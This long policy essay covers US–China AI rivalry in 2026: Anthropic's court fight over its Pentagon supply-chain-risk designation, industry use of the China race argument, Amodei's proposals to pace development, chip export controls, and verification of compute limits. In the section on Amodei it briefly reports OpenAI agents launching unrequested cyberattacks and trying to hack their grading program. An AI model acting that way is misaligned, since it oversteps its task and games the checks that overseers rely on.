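Anthropic was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks. Its terms barred the use of that model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts. Days later Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. His department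 ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and forbade contractors to use it in their work for the military.

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August. The law before her defined a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that a supplier does neither by enforcing its contract in good faith. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking out.

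In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the government in September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that the Pentagon had ample grounds under a law covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and Claude had refused some requests from government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. The majority held that only the effect of Anthropic's training on the product mattered, not the company's motives.

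*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic later resolved the refusals and that the government dropped its claim that the company could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The majority's reasoning could also apply very widely, since every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argues that the majority has stretched a law meant for hostile foreigners to cover any government contractor.

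The ruling may not last. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

Two days later, Michael explained the Pentagon's position in a CNBC interview, transcribed in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said the military's suppliers make weapons, so a model they are not allowed to use for that work is a supply risk. The bans he complained of, on battlefield management and weapons development, are broader than the two prohibitions in the court's account. CNBC reported that the military had kept using Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after talks broke down.

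The US government chose to lose Anthropic, a leading supplier, rather than let a company limit what it could do. That choice was easier because other American companies had models to offer. A government that put having the best model above everything else would probably have accepted Anthropic's terms. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, but it later carried out the largest share sale in history. Unlike General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the Pentagon had to negotiate over a company's terms of service. It could refuse to buy Claude and make its contractors do the same, but it could not get Claude on the terms it wanted or decide what Anthropic would build next.

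### The race as an argument at home

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The New Yorker reported the story. Transformer retells it, among many others, in an article that draws on a 2026 paper about how the technology industry has used the race with China. The article's author wrote that paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh and two colleagues.

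Technology companies and investors have often cited competition with China to resist regulation. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave America behind its Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests before the release of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Others have cited competition to seek government support. In its advice on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times while arguing for faster data centre building, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a 2026 study of Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently appealed to hostility and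 competition between countries. Industry's share of witnesses in AI hearings rose from 13 per cent in 2017 to 37 per cent in 2025.

Anthropic and Nvidia both describe a race between America and China, but they want opposite policies on chip sales. Anthropic wants tighter limits on sales to China so that China does not build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Anthropic's position makes sense if the race ends with AGI, and Nvidia's does if the race is for customers. Each company would also benefit from the policy it supports, since Nvidia would sell more chips and Anthropic would face weaker Chinese competitors.

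Officials use the argument too. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". President Biden's advisers used the race to justify restricting chip exports, and President Trump's used it to justify repealing Biden's AI safety order. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law.

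Rendall and colleagues compare the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from confrontation exaggerated a foreign threat. The comparison is fair as a warning, but some people who repeat the claim sincerely believe it. Critics of the claim also have connections of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and also financed RAND, which helped shape the Biden policy.

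A better way to judge the argument is to grant that rivalry matters and ask whether loosening the rules would help. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, takes this approach in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that the country's lead will last, that the rules really slow innovation, and that the extra speed adds more to national security than losing the safeguards takes away.

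Abiri disputes the first assumption, arguing that leads have vanished within months. He answers the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment, and that environmental standards helped produce Tesla and BYD without destroying the car industry. He rejects the third, arguing that unregulated AI would help hostile states spread propaganda and small groups make biological weapons, and might lead to systems nobody can control.

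His evidence on the second point comes largely from pollution rules, and a rule that made AI companies wait six months before releasing a model would be a different kind of burden. Because leads are short, deregulation brings little advantage, but a leader only 100 days ahead could also lose first place after even a modest delay.

### Amodei's case for slowing down, and who is making it

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, published an essay asking for the pace of development to slow. His reasons were AI's growing role in building its successors and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety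 standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support for the proposal, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Companies had spent years telling Washington that it must beat China, but several of their leaders now wanted more time. President Trump rejected the proposal, and Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook".

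Amodei himself still claims there is a race. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because a Chinese lead would let China dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He writes that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, but if the lead is around 100 days, his rule allows a delay of little more than three months. The rest would have to come from a longer lead or from Chinese restraint. Amodei wants to pursue both, using tighter chip controls and stronger protection against theft to extend the lead, and talks with Beijing to seek restraint.

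Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for the most advanced models. He still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he asks what it would mean for China to lead. One country could have the model that is best at mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that the differences that matter are specific abilities that change what one side can do to the other, such as launching a cyberattack that the victim can neither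 detect nor recover from. Drones also need minerals, factories, energy and trained units, which a slightly better model does not supply. He adds the familiar warning that a very large American lead could provoke a Chinese attack.

Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI will obey China. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects will risk losing control, and that even if they keep it, they could dominate democracies. The demand for specifics is harder to answer. Amodei mentions "AI-driven drones" but does not say how large a lead would make them decisive, or how long the lead would have to last.

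Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, is more interested in who is speaking. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that when Amodei published, Anthropic was ahead of its rivals, preparing to sell shares, and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A company in that position would benefit from rules that preserve the companies' current ranking.

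Amodei can still be right despite his financial interest, and outsiders can check some of what he says. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, has investigated the OpenAI incident, and other companies have reported that AI is speeding up their research. His claim about Chinese domination is weaker because it depends on disputed military arguments, not because of his financial interest. Anthropic's interests also don't all favor the same position, since it gave up Pentagon business rather than change its terms.

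Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. He mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and this objection holds even if Amodei is right about everything else. Amodei wants laws too, but he thinks they will take time, so he would have the companies set standards together in the meantime. That would leave the companies in charge during the months Amodei considers most dangerous.

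## How Washington and Beijing have responded to each other

Most of the moves Washington and Beijing have made against each other over AI are trade rules, because companies set the pace of AI development and governments control what crosses their borders. When a government officially cites the other's move as its reason for a rule, that is good evidence of an arms race. A rule that only comes soon after the other side's move is weaker evidence, because both governments constantly revise their trade rules.

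### American controls and Chinese chips

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it tightened the rules a year later. One aim was to weaken China's military, as officials said China was using such chips for weapons, military planning and surveillance. Another was to stay ahead of China. Three weeks before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must keep as large a lead as possible in some technologies.

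China responded to the US chip controls by trying harder to make its own chips, as the China specialist Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). Chinese suppliers had nearly 41 per cent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent before 2023. Huawei aims to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips this year, and a smaller company, Cambricon, aims to make 500,000. China had set out in 2014 to become a world leader in chips by 2030, but Chan says the controls made this effort much more urgent. He reads the call for "extraordinary measures" in the latest Five-Year Plan as a response to them.

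The controls still hurt Chinese chipmakers, which cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits. They instead make several passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. Chan also thinks the shortage is the main reason Chinese developers work hard on efficiency, for example by building models that use only a small part of their network for each word. That link is harder to establish, because American companies want cheaper models too. He concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but may speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

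The clearest retaliation has been over other goods. On 29 September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi then met in South Korea and traded concessions. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China agreed to drop the rare-earth controls and end its retaliation against American chip companies. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, as Swanson (2025) explains in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*.

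In June 2026 China's commerce ministry restricted exports to ten American entities. The ministry said it was responding to Washington's addition of Chinese firms to the US list of "Chinese military companies", though the dispute was not specifically about AI (MOFCOM, 2026).

### The chips that Beijing turned away

American policy on chip sales to China loosened under President Trump. In 2025 he blocked and then allowed sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip. Around August, Beijing in effect stopped its companies from buying it. After trade talks, Trump also allowed licensed sales of the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20.

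US officials formally cleared the H200 in January 2026. That same week, Chinese customs told shipping agents that the chip could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies not to buy it unless they had to, according to TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Chinese companies had already ordered more than two million H200s at around $27,000 each, or about $54 billion. The officials gave no reason, and Reuters' sources could not tell whether Beijing wanted to keep the chip out, help Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage in trade talks.

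Beijing has since relented a little. In August ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries, though they had to keep most of their American-licensed allowance outside mainland China, as James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. That is a very large number for China, since Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to Chinese owners, in figures cited in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

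Chinese companies plainly want the H200, but their government is holding them back. By the end of October, a server with eight of the chips cost about three times as much in mainland China as a year before. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China, which is trying to build its own chips.

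Beijing has accepted slower progress to depend less on the United States, which has cut off its chip supply before. A government that believed the first country to reach human-level AI would dominate the world would probably take every chip it could get. Beijing's choice therefore fits Chan's view that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI and want AI mainly as a tool for industry and public services. But if Chinese leaders expect a long contest, and expect Washington to cut off chips again when it matters most, they may also see building their own as the better way to win.

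### Copied models and rented chips

Chinese developers have other ways to make up for missing chips, which Americans have tried to block. One is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By April 2026 Anthropic had accused several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of doing this on a large scale. OpenAI and Google DeepMind described similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was sending the questions. The committee that heard Chan's testimony called its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

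Chan presents distillation as one of the ways Chinese developers cope with a shortage of computing power. If so, American controls may have encouraged the copying that Americans now complain about, although a company with plenty of chips could also save money by learning from a rival's model. Chan takes the accusations seriously but doubts that they explain China's progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese developers publish.

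Chinese companies can also get round the controls by renting chips in a third country. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them from escaping existing limits "through remote computing arrangements", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China access to more computing power than about 750 H100s or H200s provide. Data centres must also find out who owns their customers.

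This rule is explicitly a response to Chinese behaviour, since its stated purpose is to stop Chinese companies from getting round earlier rules. The US government was divided over it. The department's announcement pointedly described the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of the split in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the American side in AI talks with China.

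### China's draft controls on exporting AI

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The proposal would ban some exports, such as AI agents built for defence or critical infrastructure, and require a licence for others, including the inner workings of very capable models.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) sets out three thresholds for those models. A company would need a licence if its model took at least 10^26 calculations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), or ranked among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached the training threshold, and the largest took about a fifth as much computing. Four have passed the parameter threshold.

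China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not aimed at any country, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. It also said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But Lian Jye Su, an analyst at Omdia, told the Associated Press that the revision could be a response to Western restrictions, according to Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. According to the same report, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic in June to bar foreigners from two of its most powerful models, but later lifted the restriction.

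A link to American policy is plausible, but it is an inference. The 10^26 threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which suggests that Chinese officials were borrowing from American rules as well as reacting to them. China also has more to protect than it used to. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but Beijing had the deal undone. Under the draft, Beijing could block such a sale by refusing an export licence.

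The draft exempts technology that companies have already made public, and most leading Chinese models are free to download. That exemption would be odd if the aim were to keep AI from the United States. The National's *China targets AI technology exports with new controls as US trade truce* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, nevertheless expected Washington to respond with its own restrictions. The American rule on rented chips came a month later, but it had long been in preparation and its stated purpose does not refer to the Chinese draft.

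### What the two presidents agreed

The two governments were also talking while these restrictions accumulated. In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, where he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the words of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When Xi came to Washington in September, they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

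Some of what officials have announced appears in both governments' documents, and some rests on a remark to reporters.

| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| November 2026 | Work together to keep AI under human control | China's written account |
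| November 2026 | Humans take part in all military decisions made with AI | A television interview with Bessent |
| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks to reporters |

Xi's 2024 commitment with President Biden is narrow but clear, and Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm* reports that China's summary of the meeting repeated the American wording. The September texts also match closely, but the American version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls on int'l* (2026), uses "Super Intelligence" throughout, while the Chinese version in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) keeps "artificial intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

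Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Both countries face these dangers, so neither would have to give up an advantage to discuss them. The September announcement of the incident channel gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would count or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

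The November understanding on military decisions would matter most if it were firm, but VOA, the American state broadcaster, did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's account of what Xi told Trump, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), refers to human control in general and does not mention military limits. Bessent used both "any military decisions" and "major military actions" to describe what the understanding covers. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments would still have to settle which operations count and how much a human must do. An officer could be involved by approving a whole campaign or by approving each strike.

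Neither president presented any of this as an end to the contest. Bessent said in the same interview that the United States "must stay ahead", and Trump repeated that "whoever wins SI wins", as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. In September the US secretary of war had announced a new command for autonomous warfare. The two countries could ban machines from launching major attacks and still compete, just as the United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline while they built thousands of warheads. Such a ban would make an accidental war less likely without slowing AI development.

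### What a limit on AI would have to count

An agreement to slow down would need something both sides can count, a way to check the count, and a way to respond to cheating. Cold War treaties had the first two. Missile silos were visible by satellite, and under treaties signed in 1987 and 1991, American inspectors checked what left a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia.

An AI model is a file that its holder can copy in hours, leaving nothing for satellites to detect. Further training can also improve the model's abilities. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is no easier to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other.

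Chips are easier to monitor, since they are physical objects that need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Most proposals therefore limit the number of calculations used to train a model and check compliance by monitoring chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, compare eight such proposals. Four would make training illegal above a set limit, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 calculations.

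How easily a country could cheat depends heavily on the ceiling. The table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three possible ceilings, assuming each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100.

| Ceiling on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 | 8 years | 9½ months | 29 days |
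| 10^27 | 79 years | 8 years | 9½ months |

A high ceiling is therefore fairly easy to enforce but allows more powerful models than a low one, which a country could break in a small building. The ceiling would also have to fall over time. If better methods make each calculation three times as effective every year, as 2025 estimates suggested, a model that takes 10^27 calculations today would take about 10^26 in two years. A site with 10,000 chips could then train it in less than a year rather than eight. Missile treaties did not have this problem, because a warhead did not become more powerful after the two sides had counted it.

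### Whether inspectors could find the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: watching the chips in known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They think the first is achievable with inspectors, sealed cameras, measurements of power use, and repeat runs of some of a company's declared training. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that counting chips by their serial numbers could start within a year, and joint monitoring of data centre gates, modelled on the 1991 missile treaty, within two.

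New chips are also easy to track at present, because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the best processors, and three firms make the fast memory those processors need. But China is working hard to build a supply chain without these companies, and American controls have given it more reason to do so. The more it succeeds, the more an agreement would depend on letting foreign inspectors into Chinese chip factories. Inspectors would at least be able to find the factories that make leading chips, since nobody can yet hide one.

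Finding hidden chips is the weak point. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building its size. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips has the same sort of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. If a government were, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

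Sales records can help find sites that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, enough for ten hidden sites of 100,000 chips each. But each government also has spies, and a large secret project needs engineers, any of whom might talk. The estimate of what satellites can find comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

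The technical case for checking a high ceiling is therefore reasonably good, at least for the next few years. The politics are harder, because the United States and China would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, and they already restrict each other's chips and accuse each other of stealing technology. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and commercial objections, and do not consider how the two countries would check each other's enforcement.

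Washington and Beijing would also have to decide how to respond to cheating, a question Koopmanschap and Barten leave to others. The honest side could resume its own training, cut off chip supplies or threaten sabotage, but only if it acted before the cheating side finished training. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could pass a ceiling of 10^26 calculations in a month. Arms control has rarely moved that fast. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 missile treaty in 2014 but didn't withdraw from it until 2019.

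## What plans the United States government has

The United States government has no single plan for human-level AI. Its policy is spread across an action plan, three executive orders, one section of a defence law and a voluntary agreement with companies. The only official call for a national programme to build such AI came from a commission that advises Congress, and Congress did not act on it.

### What became of the new Manhattan Project

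The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's first recommendation in its November 2024 report was that Congress establish and fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that equal or beat people in every kind of thinking and surpass the best human minds at every task. That is a much higher standard than doing most work as well as an ordinary competent person.

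The commission had in mind something closer to a very large purchasing programme than to the secret government laboratory the name suggests. The executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defence would give their supplies the military's highest priority rating, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders before anyone else's. The commission gave no budget or dates and did not explain who would control the AI once it existed.

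Two years later, Congress has neither created nor funded such a programme, though parts of the idea have appeared separately. In November 2025 President Trump compared a new effort to use AI in science with the Manhattan Project, but the effort does not aim to build AGI. A month later AGI appeared in a defence law, which requires the Pentagon to prepare for AGI but does not direct the Pentagon to build it.

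### Dominance as a goal

The administration's main plan, the White House's *Winning the Race* (2025), opens with the president's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Its three parts cover innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. Many of its nearly one hundred federal actions are practical, such as quicker permits for data centres and power lines, help for companies that export American AI, and tests of frontier models for security risks. The plan names a responsible department for most of the actions but sets deadlines for few of them. It provides no money, because only Congress can do that.

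Dominance is also a strange goal, because it depends on how American AI compares with rivals' AI, not on how capable it is. The United States could dominate with ordinary AI as long as everyone else's was worse. The plan would need little rewriting if human-level AI turned out to be impossible.

It therefore suits a contest like the Anglo-German naval race better than one with a finish line. But the British could check their position against a rule, adopted in 1889, that the Royal Navy should match the next two largest fleets combined. The nearest American equivalent is David Sacks's test of 80 per cent of the world's users, which measures market share.

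### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the programme that looks most like Apollo on paper. The order describes a "decisive race" for AI leadership, according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*. The Energy Department has to build a single platform that joins the supercomputers and scientific data of its national laboratories, trains models on them and uses those models to run robotic laboratories, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission*. The platform is meant to work as a loop in which a model designs an experiment, robots carry it out, and the results improve the model.

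The White House wants this to expand the productivity of federal research dramatically "within a decade". The order gave the energy secretary 60 days to list at least twenty scientific challenges, 120 days to identify a first set of data and models, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show a first version of the platform working on at least one challenge.

Genesis has a target, dated steps and a cabinet member in charge, and the president's science adviser coordinates other agencies. Its funding has to come from whatever Congress gives the department.

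Genesis aims to improve science, and its priorities are biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, space, quantum technology and chips. The Energy Department could meet every deadline with models that predict the properties of alloys very well but can't do most other mental work. Genesis has one possible link to the race for human-level AI, which is that better chips would speed up AI development in general. A company could still reach human-level AI without any help from Genesis.

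### The June order: a threshold without a brake

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that deals with frontier models. Much of it assigns tasks for defending government networks, most with 30-day deadlines. The rest sets up a way for officials to see powerful models early.

The executive order gave agencies 60 days to create classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government can choose together. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given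 the government 90 days.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and the order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models. American policy was stricter under President Biden, whose 2023 order used a Korean War law to make developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests.

The June order is still the closest thing in force to a rule for the arrival of human-level AI, because it has a threshold, a named official who applies it and a period for examining the model. But the threshold measures hacking ability. A human-level AI would almost certainly cross it, since finding flaws in software is mental work, and a much narrower system might cross it too. The order also contains no next step if the NSA finds something alarming. Early access is for strengthening the defences of banks, hospitals and power companies before criminals get similar tools.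 That makes sense for hacking, because defenders can repair software, but it would help much less with a model that its own developer could not control.

Officials have gone beyond the voluntary scheme. In June, for example, the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from two models.

### The Pentagon's committee on AGI

Congress has gone further than the White House, at least in naming AGI. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) required the secretary of defence to set up a committee by 1 April 2026, under the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Senator Mike Rounds had proposed nearly the same body in a July 2025 bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee* (2025). The final version gives the committee a vaguer name, but its list of duties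 mentions AGI repeatedly.

The committee must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve" AGI. It must forecast which technologies could lead to such systems, including AI agents, brain-like chips and cognitive science, and assess whether America's adversaries are pursuing AGI and how to defend against it. Its strategy for the Pentagon's own use of such AI should set measurable goals, explain how people will keep the ability to override the systems, and identify the money, staff and infrastructure the department will need.

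If the committee did all this well, its report would be the best official American document on human-level AI. But it would be a plan for one department to receive the technology. The committee's duties don't include how the country reaches human-level AI or what civilian authorities do when it arrives.

The law defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so the committee will have to choose its own definition or leave the term undefined, as Congress did.

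The report is due on 31 January 2027, with an unclassified part for the public. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the committee has no staff or budget, that its members are very busy and may send deputies, and that it might meet only three or four times before the deadline. As of 30 June, they could find no public sign that the committee existed, although the law does not require the Pentagon to announce it. In March, Senator Jim Banks asked the Pentagon for a briefing on its plans. The committee's authority expires at the end of 2027, three months before OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.

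Another section of the same law gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to develop a standard way of assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess the major ones it uses. Developers will have replaced today's models several times by then. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June proposed a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative".

The Pentagon's leaders have cared more about speed. In January a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) called for "Military AI Dominance", and Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A presidential memorandum of 5 June gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said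 in September that up to two million people a week were using its GenAI.mil platform, compared with about 80,000 users of AI across the department before. He describes the companies' "commercial dominance" as something for the military to harness in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. This is a plan for diffusion, the second of Kahl and Mitre's five races, and judging by the number of users, it seems to be going well.

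The Pentagon also accounts for the largest sum in any of these plans. Its budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $46 billion for AI infrastructure that the government would own, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is more than twice the value of the federal AI contracts and grants that Stanford counted over twelve years, but only about a fifth of what Amazon alone expects to invest in 2026. With its own computers, the Pentagon would depend less on AI companies, which probably appeals to it after its dispute with Anthropic.

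Congress may not fund the request. The administration put it into a special budget bill that can pass the Senate with a simple majority. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, conceded that such a bill is no longer a realistic route, as Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports. He said the administration would look for "different vehicles". The Senate's defence bill moves some of the special requests into the ordinary budget, but MeriTalk lists its priorities as missile defence, autonomous systems and munitions.

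### A new name, and a promise from the companies

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in its documents. The full text of the order is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For now the new term has the same legal definition as the old one, so it also covers programs that recommend films. The president's science adviser had until 28 November to propose a new legal definition that reflects what today's best systems can do.

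That definition could matter more than the name. If Congress defined the term by ability, American law would for the first time set a threshold that ordinary software does not meet. If the phrase still means all AI, a promise to lead the world in "Super Intelligence" will be no easier to check than a promise of dominance. The Hindustan Times describes the name change as an attempt to improve the technology's image. It cites a poll in which 71 per cent of people wanted stricter guardrails and 73 per cent would oppose a data centre in their community.

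Hours before signing the order, Trump had lunch with nearly two dozen technology leaders, and the heads of several companies signed an accord with the White House. They agreed to have independent auditors check whether their systems work as intended, and to try to ensure that their AI does not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The agreement is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

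The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying with the accord.

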